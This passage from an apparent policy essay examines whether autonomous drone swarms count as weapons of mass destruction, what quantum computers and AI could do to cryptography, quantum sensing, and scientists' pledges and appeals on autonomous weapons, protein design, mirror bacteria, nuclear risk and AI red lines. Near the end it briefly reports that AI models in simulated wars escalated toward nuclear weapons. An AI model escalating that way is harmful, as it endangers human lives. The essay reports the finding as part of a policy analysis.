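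Kallenborn replies that freedom from emotion and bias helps only once a machine's judgement is close to a human's, and that the point about reporting abuses applies to mixed teams of humans and robots, not to robots fighting alone. He also says that robots are too valuable for armies to let them take many more risks than soldiers do. This conflicts with the rest of his case, in which he expects swarms to overwhelm defences because they are cheap and disposable. He accepts that Arkin has shown the problem might be solvable.

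Arkin assumes that commanders would use robots in the same places and against the same people as they use soldiers. Russell compares this to expecting armies to use cruise missiles only where they once used spears. His objection holds even if the machines become very accurate, because an accurate weapon can kill more civilians than a less accurate one if armies use it much more often.

Machines have improved unevenly since 2020. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that they are generally more reliable at identifying platforms, such as vehicles, than at judging whether a person is a combatant. Kallenborn's premise therefore still looks right for swarms that target people, but weaker for swarms that attack tanks or warships. He concedes that warships on the open sea are easier to recognise. A fully autonomous swarm that could attack only warships would fit his definition, but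 it would not be indiscriminate in the way his argument requires.

The number of civilians a swarm targets can depend as much on where it is used as on its software. Suppose that a swarm correctly identifies 95 per cent of soldiers and mistakes 1 per cent of civilians for soldiers. In a town with 1,000 soldiers and 99,000 civilians, it would target 950 soldiers and 990 civilians. On a front line with 1,000 soldiers and 100 civilians, it would target the same number of soldiers but only one civilian. Real errors could be worse because drones in a swarm share information. Kallenborn warns that one drone might mistake civilian vehicles for military transports and pass the mistake on to all the others.

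Russell and the Future of Life Institute want the same label for nearly the opposite reason. Russell calls autonomous weapons "cheap, selective, scalable", and fears that a swarm could kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group. The institute says in its post that these weapons can choose among targets much better than other WMD, which makes people more likely to use them. It adds that a biological weapon that infected only people with certain genes would still count as a WMD and arguably be more worrying. Both views of the technology can be true, because software might recognise a man of a certain age long before it could judge whether he was surrendering.

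Kallenborn accepts that better recognition of civilians would remove his reason for calling swarms WMDs, but it would not remove Russell's. Russell's reason is more convincing here, because an attacker who wants to kill civilians, like those who worry Choussat, would not use software that spares them. Under Kallenborn's test, one software update could also turn a WMD into a conventional weapon and another could turn it back, and an inspector could not see the difference from outside.

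### Four jobs that WMD have done

Kallenborn also asks whether swarms could do what states and terrorists have wanted from WMD. He judges them by the harm they can do, the defences against them, their stealth and how long they can remain a threat.

| Role | Kallenborn's assessment | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Mass killing | Strong | Infantry and crowds have little protection |
| Deterrence | Weak | Opponents have many possible defences, so the threat is less reliable than a nuclear one |
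| Keeping an enemy out of an area | Useful in some contexts | Numbers can overwhelm defences, but batteries and weather limit how long drones can stay |
| Assassination | Useful in some contexts | Numbers can overwhelm guards, but the target may see or hear the drones coming |

For area denial, he cites a model in which eight drones overwhelmed an American destroyer's defences and hit it about four times, although jamming could reduce the number of hits. For assassination, he thinks a swarm would suit only attackers who don't mind being identified, and that a single drone would usually be stealthier. By 2021 he was less dismissive of swarms as a deterrent and thought they might serve states without nuclear weapons.

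Governments that want to prevent a war have more reliable options than drone swarms. But a swarm could massacre unprotected people even if some of its drones never arrived. Kallenborn suggests that swarms might attract states planning genocide.

### What the label would change

Classifying swarms as WMD would have its clearest legal effect under the treaties that bar such weapons from space and the seabed. The Outer Space Treaty allows conventional weapons in orbit, so it would prohibit an orbiting swarm only if the swarm counted as a WMD. The Seabed Treaty applies only beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Even there, it might not prohibit a swarm classified as a WMD, because the United States has read the treaty as allowing submarines to rest on the bottom, and a state could make the same argument for drones that can swim away.

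Few civilians live in orbit or on the seabed, and swarms there would mostly threaten satellites and ships, respectively. Kallenborn's two reasons for classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction are therefore weakest where these treaties would apply. He wants the United States to declare that the treaties cover such swarms, but a declaration would not bind other governments. Kallenborn (2020) also warns in *In Defense of ‘WMD’* that states might leave the treaties to keep their swarms, which would make it easier to put nuclear weapons in space or on the seabed.

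He also argues that the use of a WMD can justify military intervention. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll, 17 per cent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, but 63 per cent did if the government used chemical weapons on its people. The United States struck Syria in 2017 and 2018 after chemical attacks. But the poll question named chemical weapons, so the result shows the effect of those weapons, not of the term "WMD". Kallenborn himself uses it to show that the public reacts strongly without the broader term. The label also would not make an intervention legal, since the UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

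Classifying autonomous swarms as WMD would also strengthen the case for new non-proliferation rules. Kallenborn suggests extending Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, to ready-made autonomous swarms and the software that runs them. He points out that the United States, Russia and China have joined the main WMD treaties but not the landmine treaty. This comparison supports his case less than he hopes, because the main treaties ban or restrict particular weapons by name, and governments could do the same for swarms without calling them WMD.

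### Stretching the term

Critics of the term "WMD" say that it makes unequal dangers sound alike. Before the Iraq war of 2003, officials could use it to refer to suspected chemical and biological weapons while also bringing nuclear weapons to mind. Adding swarms would widen the range of dangers it covers even further. Kallenborn replies that "CBRN" is no better, which is a good defence of having some general category but doesn't show that swarms belong in it.

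Any rule would need a threshold, and Kallenborn's provisional one might stretch the term. He starts from 1,000 drones, each with as much explosive as a hand grenade. Together they would carry about 180 kilograms, roughly as much as two ordinary 500-pound aircraft bombs. Spread over a crowd, that explosive could kill many more people than the two bombs would, but probably far fewer than a nuclear weapon. Kallenborn admits that his threshold is arbitrary and proposes a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the power of their weapons.

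Russell acknowledges that drone attacks can grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line. He considers them more dangerous than nuclear weapons in this respect, because no single step would shock governments into stopping. The lack of a clear line also makes it hard to decide when a swarm counts as a WMD. By Russell's criterion, a swarm that a few people could use to kill tens of thousands would count, whether or not the drones communicated with one another. None of the swarms used in war so far comes close to that, and a government that called them WMD would make it easier for others to dismiss the term when someone used nerve gas.

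## What quantum computing could and could not add

A quantum computer could matter to weapons of mass destruction only by calculating something that a weapons programme or an army needs and ordinary computers cannot calculate in time. Vestergaard reports a general view that quantum technologies improve existing capabilities and do not create weapons of their own.

People have proposed three weapons-related calculations for quantum computers: breaking the encryption that protects weapons secrets and military messages, simulating molecules, and simulating the physics of nuclear weapons. All three need machines far larger and more reliable than today's. Codebreaking would probably matter most, and researchers have worked out its requirements in the most detail.

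### What quantum computers are good at

An exact description of 50 qubits takes 2⁵⁰ numbers. At 16 bytes each, they fill about 18 petabytes, roughly three times the memory of El Capitan, the supercomputer Lawrence Livermore uses to simulate nuclear weapons. Each extra qubit doubles the memory needed, and an exact description of 300 qubits would take more numbers than there are atoms in the visible universe. Electrons in a molecule follow the same quantum rules, so chemists would like a machine whose parts behave as electrons do. Ordinary computers can still simulate some larger systems, though, because an approximation is often good enough.

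Each additional qubit doubles the size of the mathematical description of a quantum computer's state. Schoernig and Sauer write that it ideally doubles the computer's performance, but a larger description does not mean greater speed.

A quantum computer is much faster only on problems where wrong answers can be made to cancel out, and there is almost no way to do that when guessing a secret key. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches N possibilities in roughly √N steps, and other researchers proved that no quantum computer can do fundamentally better. AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys in its smallest version. Grover's method would need about 2⁶⁴ steps to find the right one, which would take nearly 600,000 years at a million steps a second. A hundred machines splitting the keys between them would finish only ten times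 sooner, because searching a hundredth of the keys still takes a tenth of the steps.

### How a quantum computer would break encryption

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key without having shared one before. RSA, the classic system, uses a public number that is the product of two large primes known only to the owner. Its security relies on the difficulty of factoring that number, which in RSA-2048 is 2,048 bits long, or 617 digits. Many newer systems rely on a different mathematical problem, based on elliptic curves, that allows shorter keys. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems.

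Shor turned factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has a length of four. Half of that length is two, so the next step uses 7², which leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for any computer to step through. A quantum computer can put the exponent into a combination of all its possible values, calculate all the remainders together, and make most of the lengths that don't fit cancel out. Measuring the result gives a strong clue to the true length, and an ordinary computer then completes the calculation.

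The danger depends on which secrets an attacker decrypts. Weapon designs would provide some of the knowledge needed to build a weapon, but they would mostly help a state that already had fissile material and laboratories. The attacker would also need a copy of the encrypted files, which is hard to get if a laboratory never sends them over an outside network. Military messages could reveal where missiles are or what a government intends to do in a crisis. This might reassure a rival if the messages showed no sign of an attack, but a rival that learned where the missiles were might be tempted to strike them first.

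Shor's algorithm would also let an attacker forge digital signatures and perhaps use them to send false orders or software updates. Governments disclose little about how they protect nuclear launch orders, but the algorithm would not help against systems that use secret keys delivered in advance by courier.

### How large a machine it would take

Physical qubits make errors in about one operation in a thousand, and factoring RSA-2048 takes billions of operations. Engineers therefore plan to spread each "logical" qubit over many physical ones, so that the machine can find and correct errors as it runs. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) worked out the resources needed for a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours.

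One run would last about 12 hours and use up to 1,600 logical qubits, with a million rounds of error checking every second. Across all the qubits, that makes about 69 trillion chances for an error (1,600 × 43,200 × 1,000,000). If an error occurred on average once in a quadrillion chances, about 93 per cent of runs would finish without one.

Such reliability takes many physical qubits. Gidney's design has 1,280 logical qubits in storage, each needing 430 physical qubits, and 131 in active use, each needing 1,352. An area for calculation needs another 170,352, for a total of 897,864. Gidney rounds this up to a million to leave some slack. The machine would need about nine runs on average, or roughly five days, to factor one number.

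In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå had estimated 20 million qubits and eight hours, under the same hardware assumptions. Gidney's later estimate uses fewer qubits entirely because of better algorithms and error correction. He wrote that he saw no way to cut the number tenfold again without changing those assumptions, and the much lower estimates published in 2026 do change them.

*The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses a more efficient error-correcting code, which requires links between distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using single atoms that lasers hold and move. The 10,000 figure is for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. Breaking RSA-2048 with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms would take years at best. In cat qubits, a type of superconducting qubit, one of the two main kinds of error is rare.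 The estimate in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes that this error never happens, and the number of qubits roughly doubles without that assumption. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) assumes the same hardware as Gidney but shortens the calculation.

| Estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time to break one RSA-2048 key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Flat grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
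| Gidney, 2025 | Flat grid | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Links between distant qubits | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | Movable atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | Cat qubits | About 23,000 | 3 days |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | Flat grid | 1 million | 2.7 days |

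All of these are calculations about machines that nobody has built. A machine with fewer qubits but many long-distance links may be harder to make well than a larger, simpler grid. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this argument and treats a flat grid of half a million qubits as the likelier way to break elliptic-curve cryptography. Even the simple grid is idealised. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney assumes no defective qubits, and real chips have some.

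The time needed to break each key also matters. A machine that took five days per RSA key could break about 73 a year, so its owner would have to choose targets carefully. Elliptic-curve keys would offer less protection. Cain and colleagues cite an estimate that a machine with half a million qubits could break one in tens of minutes. At 30 minutes each, that machine could break about 17,500 a year.

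### How far today's machines fall short

Cain and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the most advanced processors had at most a few hundred physical qubits. One group had trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array but had not yet computed with them. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* reported that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase had run an algorithm on 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones. Their researchers had not shown that the whole calculation was protected from errors.

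*A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a run with 70 logical qubits that would have taken ordinary supercomputers years. Gidney's attack needs about 20 times as many logical qubits and, at roughly five days, would take nearly 500 times as long. Some logical qubits are also much better protected against errors than others, so the counts are not directly comparable. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005 per cent, or one in 200,000, for Quantinuum's Helios processor. That is about five billion times Gidney's one in a quadrillion, though the two rates may not measure quite the same thing.

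Progress could still be fast. Suppose, as an illustration, that the best processors have 500 useful qubits and that the number doubles every year. They would reach 100,000 in about eight years and a million in about 11. If the number doubled every two years, they would take about 15 and 22 years. A machine with enough qubits would still fail if the qubits were not reliable enough. This uncertainty is one reason governments have begun to control exports of quantum machines before any can break a code.

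### How long secrets have to last

An attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it when a suitable machine exists. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. Data is therefore at risk if

years it must stay secret + years needed to change the encryption > years until a capable machine exists

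This rule, often credited to the mathematician Michele Mosca, is about the last message sent before the encryption is changed. Suppose a capable machine is 15 years away and changing the encryption takes four years.

| Information | Must stay secret for | Plus four years to change | At risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for an exercise next month | Under 1 year | Under 5 | No |
| A negotiating position | 10 years | 14 | No, but only just |
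| The identity of a spy | 30 years | 34 | Yes |
| A nuclear weapon design | 50 years | 54 | Yes |

If the change took six years, the negotiating position would also be at risk. Even an immediate change would be too late to protect copies of the weapon design that someone had already recorded, since 50 is greater than 15. Designs need such long protection because the physics doesn't go out of date, whereas a military can replace a code or move a missile.

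To forge a signed order, by contrast, an attacker needs a quantum computer while the recipient still trusts the old signature system. The risk therefore arises only if replacing that system takes longer than building the computer.

The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that researchers think quantum computers cannot solve quickly. The American standards institute NIST published its first standards for it in 2024. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order has brought forward the federal deadline for completing the switch from 2035 to 2030. If someone sent a weapon design under the older encryption just before a switch in 2030, and the design had to stay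 secret for 50 years, any capable quantum computer built before 2080 would put it at risk.

Gidney supports phasing out vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035, although he doesn't expect a quantum computer large enough to break them by 2030. He explains, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." This is sound for secrets that must be kept for a long time, because a leaked weapon design can't be taken back, whereas changing systems early mostly takes money and effort.

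### AI can weaken codes without a quantum computer

AI may threaten cryptography sooner than quantum computing does. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so someone else could find them too.

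The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They told the US government, and both plan to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Tsai quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, as advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not show that anyone can now read RSA-encrypted messages.

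The statement also excludes separate results from the same week, in which Anthropic weakened some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the NIST standards meant to replace RSA and elliptic curves. Otto reports that the method does not break either standard in practice but left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described a serious weakness in HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES. Neither finding affected systems in use.

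AI is also reducing the computation needed for the quantum attack. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) presents a factoring calculation redesigned with the help of language models. It needs fewer than one billion Toffoli gates, the operations that account for most of the computation, while Gidney's version needs about 6.5 billion.

The last term in the exposure rule should therefore be the number of years until anyone has any method of breaking the encryption. This is harder to estimate than the progress of quantum hardware, because a mathematical discovery can stay secret, while outsiders can roughly track the size of quantum processors. The new standards remain the better choice, since the old ones have a known quantum attack and at least one now has an undisclosed weakness as well. But an organisation that changes its encryption once and cannot easily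 change it again would be taking a risk with any secret that must be kept for decades.

### Simulating molecules

A molecule's behaviour depends on its electrons, and the number of ways they can be arranged grows exponentially with the molecule's size. Chemists usually use approximations, which work well for most small molecules but are less reliable where many electrons strongly affect one another, often around metal atoms. A quantum computer could represent the electrons directly and calculate their energy, which helps chemists predict how a reaction will go.

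A standard test case is FeMoco, the cluster of iron and molybdenum that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use. Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated in 2021 that simulating it would take about four million physical qubits and just under four days. Estimates have fallen since, as they have for codebreaking. The two tasks need much the same machine, so a laboratory that built one for fertiliser research would have most of what it needed to break codes. The design in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, for example, reuses components from one for FeMoco.

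Simulating molecules on quantum computers could help chemists develop medicines and catalysts, and conceivably toxic chemicals. But it would give attackers little they don't already have. Ordinary computers already handle most small molecules well, and an accurate energy calculation would not remove the practical obstacles that remained after the MegaSyn experiment produced its list of toxic candidates. At most, a state programme with good chemists might save some laboratory time.

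Vestergaard expects quantum simulation to model both the precursors of weapons and their "signatures", the traces by which inspectors recognise them. Modelling signatures may be more valuable, because an inspector who knows what to look for can use the result immediately, while a weapons maker still has to do all the practical work.

### Simulating nuclear weapons

After the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, its weapons laboratories came to rely on supercomputers, old test data and experiments without a nuclear explosion. Much of a weapon simulation follows hot material, radiation and neutrons through space and time, using equations that describe enormous numbers of particles together. These equations don't have the exponential difficulty of simulating a system of qubits, so a quantum computer couldn't necessarily take over the simulations, even though nuclear physics is quantum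 physics.

Quantum computers are also badly suited to this kind of work. They naturally perform linear operations, in which the effects of two inputs add up, but the equations for violently moving fluids are not linear. Engineers want a detailed map of temperature and pressure at millions of points, but each run of a quantum computer yields only a short string of bits. Loading the starting conditions could also take long enough to cancel any gain in speed.

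A quantum computer might help with some of the inputs, such as how matter behaves at extreme temperatures and pressures. Nicholas Rubin and colleagues studied a problem of this type for civilian fusion research in *Quantum computation of stopping power for inertial fusion target design* (2023), working with researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. They estimated that the calculation would need about as many logical qubits as simulating FeMoco and about a hundred times as many operations. At the speed Lee and colleagues assumed, it would run for more than a year.

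States that already have nuclear weapons would benefit most, because they have the codes and test data that the results would improve. They might become more confident in an ageing warhead, which would weaken one argument for resuming tests. They might also become more confident in a modified design that they would otherwise have wanted to test. A state without nuclear weapons would gain much less. A better simulation would not supply the uranium or plutonium it needs, and American scientists designed the first atomic bombs in the 1940s with mechanical calculators and punched-card machines.

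### Quantum sensors and submarines

Quantum sensors are a different technology from quantum computers, with a different timetable. A quantum state is easily disturbed, which is a constant problem in a computer but useful in an instrument that measures small changes in magnetism, gravity or motion. Schoernig and Sauer note that sensors do not need large numbers of entangled particles, so engineers can build them without solving the problems that hold back quantum computers. As older examples, Vestergaard mentions hospital MRI scanners and an instrument that the Mariner IV spacecraft carried towards Mars in 1964.

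Navigation is probably the most practical military use of quantum sensors. A vehicle that can measure its own motion precisely, or compare the local magnetic field with a map, depends less on satellite signals. If the sensors became small and cheap enough, submarines could stay hidden for longer and drones could resist one of the jamming methods that defenders now use. A group of quantum scientists has objected in a manifesto to military uses of their field, and sensors are the quantum technology closest to such use.

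The evidence falls well short of supporting claims that quantum sensors will make the oceans transparent. Schoernig and Sauer list submarine detection among the possible uses of compact magnetometers, which pick up the small disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. At a distance, that disturbance weakens with the cube of the range. A sensor 1,000 times as sensitive could therefore detect the same submarine only ten times as far away, for example at 5 kilometres instead of 500 metres.

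Even that assumes sensitivity is the limit. Waves, rocks on the seabed, passing ships and changes in the Earth's own field also affect a magnetometer, and a better instrument picks them up more clearly too. Several sensors working together could remove some of this noise, and AI might help recognise what remained. The method would be most useful in a strait or near a port, where the searcher already knows roughly where the submarine will pass. A missile submarine on patrol can stay far from such places, in an area of ocean much too large for a few short-range sensors to cover.

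## What scientists have pledged and asked for

Most of the major public statements scientists have signed since 2015 ask governments for rules, and few restrict what the signers themselves do. News reports often call both kinds of statement a pledge, but signers can keep a promise about their own work without anyone's permission, while a request achieves nothing until the people it addresses agree.

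The campaign against autonomous weapons began with requests. In 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and in 2017 the founders of 116 technology companies asked the UN to act. According to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), people involved in these letters promised individually for the first time in 2018 not to develop such weapons.

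### Promises about the signers' own work

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) commits its signers to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. The institute announced it in Stockholm on 18 July 2018 with the support of over 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 people from 90 countries (Future of Life Institute, 2018). Supporters included Google DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis, as well as Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The pledge now has 5,218 signatures.

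The signers give a moral reason, that nobody may be answerable when a machine decides to kill, and a practical one, that one group acting alone could start an arms race the world lacks the means to manage. They write that autonomous weapons differ a good deal from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they do not call autonomous weapons WMD.

Signers of the pledge can still do a lot of military work, such as designing surveillance aircraft or missiles that a person aims. Other cases are harder to judge because the pledge does not define "support". Software that keeps a drone on course under jamming is equally useful whether a person or the drone chooses the target. A programmer who wrote it for drones whose targets are chosen by people might reasonably feel that they had kept the promise. The institute describes no way of checking whether signers comply, and anyone can sign through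 an online form.

Protein designers made more detailed promises in March 2024. They use AI to create new proteins for medicines and vaccines, and they worry that someone could misuse the same software. *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) contains ten voluntary commitments and had 186 signers by April 2025. It grew out of an October 2023 meeting at the University of Washington, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. The signers include David Baker and Frances Arnold, who both won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz.

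Signers agree not to do research that is likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse. They promise to keep evaluating their software for risks, review the field at regular, secure meetings and report worrying research. They also promise to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

The promise about buying DNA is probably the most useful. A protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it. That usually starts with an order for DNA, which leaves an invoice that a university or journal could ask to see. Nobody can audit a promise to avoid research "likely" to cause harm, because honest scientists will disagree about what is likely.

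The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes the duties to report concerns and to buy screened DNA as "obligations". That word is a little strong, since the commitments are voluntary and each signer is asked to apply them in whatever way is appropriate. Signing also doesn't commit a scientist's employer. The duty to report comes closest to enforcement, but it depends on scientists being willing to report their colleagues. Specialists at a workshop in January 2025 drew up further recommendations for scientists, officials and funders, published as *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*.

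In January 2026, Quantum Scientists for Disarmament (2026) published a manifesto that goes much further. Its signers reject any use of their research for military purposes, population control or surveillance, and they oppose all military funding of research. They want a public database of every project at public universities that a military or defence agency funds. The idea for the manifesto came out of a workshop in Benasque, Spain, in the summer of 2025, and more than 250 quantum scientists have signed it, according to Physics World's *Quantum scientists release 'manifesto' opposing the militarization of quantum research*.

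The military uses that the manifesto lists as realistic are secure communications, satellite surveillance, clocks and sensors for navigation, and sensors for drones. It does not warn about weapons of mass destruction or claim that quantum computing would help anyone build or use them. Nuclear weapons come up mainly in passing, for example in a remark that Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear organisation, has a plan for developing quantum computers.

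The paper's main argument is about universities. Governments change, so research that a democracy funds for its own defence could later serve an authoritarian government. A university that comes to depend on military money will also find it hard to give up once the emergency has passed. These are good arguments, but they apply equally to research on conventional weapons such as tanks. The paper's claim that "weapons have never been built not to be used" is less careful, because states have built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and used two of them in war.

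The manifesto uses strong language but does not explicitly promise to turn down military money. It welcomes military-funded scientists to the debate, says it does not mean to target individuals, and accepts that many researchers have few other sources of funding. The signers also can't control how armies use their published results. Marco Cattaneo, a physicist at the University of Helsinki who co-wrote the manifesto, told Physics World that the group was "not naïve" and knew it could not stop military use completely. He would still like public universities to exclude military work and public institutes to end classified quantum research. The proposed database would show which projects take military money, but not how armies use published research.

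### Asking colleagues to hold back

The clearest request to fellow scientists concerns a hypothetical organism called a mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules of life could come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. A few biologists had worked towards making one, partly out of curiosity and partly because it might produce useful medicines.

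On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had shared that goal, warned against it in the journal *Science* and in a 299-page technical report. Two of them explain in Think Global Health that immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or clear a mirror bacterium. The viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It could then spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in people, animals and possibly plants. The scientists thought someone could build one within 10 to 30 years.

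They recommended that "research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria not be permitted" (quoted by GMWatch). AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, reports that they asked scientists to pause such work and funders to commit to not supporting it. Work on mirror bacteria with built-in safeguards would not be exempt, because someone could later remove the safeguards. Research on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, could continue.

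The scientists would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. That evidence seems hard to obtain. Many of mirror life's risks will not be understood "unless it comes into being", according to the notes of a British government expert meeting quoted in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. If so, the exception may never apply, and the request amounts to a permanent ban.

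After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined the call not to create mirror life. Two scientists writing in Think Global Health say that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research with that aim has stopped. No inspector checks this, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have confirmed they will not pay for such research. Their refusal can help prevent it, because a laboratory usually has to explain what it wants money for, but it would not stop a government or a rich group that paid for the work itself.

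Scientists also lose very little by giving up mirror bacteria. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares them with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and which some people once hoped to use for large-scale excavation. Mirror bacteria seem to offer no substantial benefit. Language models, drones and quantum sensors all have large markets, so a request to stop developing them would meet much more resistance.

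Ira Helfand and Philip Webber nevertheless made such an appeal to AI researchers in December 2026, in an open letter in The Nation (2026). Russell, the Nobel peace laureate Dmitry Muratov and over 40 leaders of disarmament groups support the letter. It calls on engineers and researchers at the leading AI companies to set limits while they still have leverage. They presumably have leverage because the companies need their skills, and they would have less if AI took over more of the research.

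### Asking governments to act

Nobel laureates have been warning about nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and 104 of them signed a declaration in 2024. In July 2025, about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago and issued *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War*. Most of it concerns traditional arms control, such as keeping the moratorium on nuclear tests, replacing the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and forgoing massive investment in missile defence. It also asks nuclear-armed states to strengthen human control over nuclear command, allow more time to judge whether information is reliable, and involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear weapons.

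The two-person rule would protect against one leader's panic or bad judgement. It would protect less against a misleading AI system, because two people who read the same faulty summary may make the same mistake. Extra time would probably help more in that case, because officials could check the summary against other evidence.

By July 2026, 129 laureates supported these recommendations, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, an annual gathering of laureates and young scientists. At the 2026 meeting, the physicist David Gross put the chance of nuclear war at about 2 per cent a year. If that rate stayed the same, the chance of avoiding nuclear war would fall to about 50 per cent after 34 years (0.98³⁴), a period Gross called the "half-life" of civilisation. The arithmetic is correct, but the 2 per cent is one physicist's estimate. At 1 per cent, his figure for the end of the twentieth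 century, the half-life would be 69 years. The term is also accurate only if any nuclear war would end civilisation, and a war with a few weapons might not.

W. E. Moerner, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told the same meeting that AI models in simulated wars had almost always escalated towards nuclear weapons. That describes Payne's games fairly well, but not the much larger benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, in which models rarely recommended using nuclear weapons.

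In September 2025, another group of scientists and politicians asked governments to agree on "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that states would prohibit in all circumstances. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported more than 200 signers at the launch, including senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic but none of the three chief executives. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, which run the campaign, now list over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations.

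The call leaves the lines undefined, but its organisers suggest examples, including bans on giving AI authority over nuclear launches and on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. They also suggest prohibiting AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction", wording that, taken literally, could cover any model that teaches chemistry well.

Chinese and Western scientists had chosen better wording in 2024. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposes that no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. This wording is close to the idea of uplift and leaves room for ordinary teaching. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a substantial increase and then measure it. The Boston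 laboratory trial with novices was too imprecise to settle the matter.

The organisers imagine enforcement through a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The publication Transformer wrote at the launch that American opposition made concrete rules unlikely. With only weeks of 2026 left, governments have no such agreement.

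In GEN's June 2026 open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, life scientists, AI developers and former White House officials call on the US Congress to make DNA companies screen their orders. Sellers would also have to verify their customers and keep records that would let investigators trace a dangerous sequence. Makers of the machines that produce DNA would face similar duties. Many large companies already do this voluntarily, but a law would also cover the rest.

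The signers of this letter call the evidence on AI's present effect "genuinely mixed" and argue that screening was worthwhile long before AI. Their argument does not depend on a frightening forecast, so people who disagree about AI could sign together, and the heads of the major AI companies signed. The letter also fills a gap left by the protein designers' 2024 commitments. A scientist who promises to buy only screened DNA affects only their own orders, and someone planning an attack would not make that promise.

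### The Rome Declaration and the developers' statement

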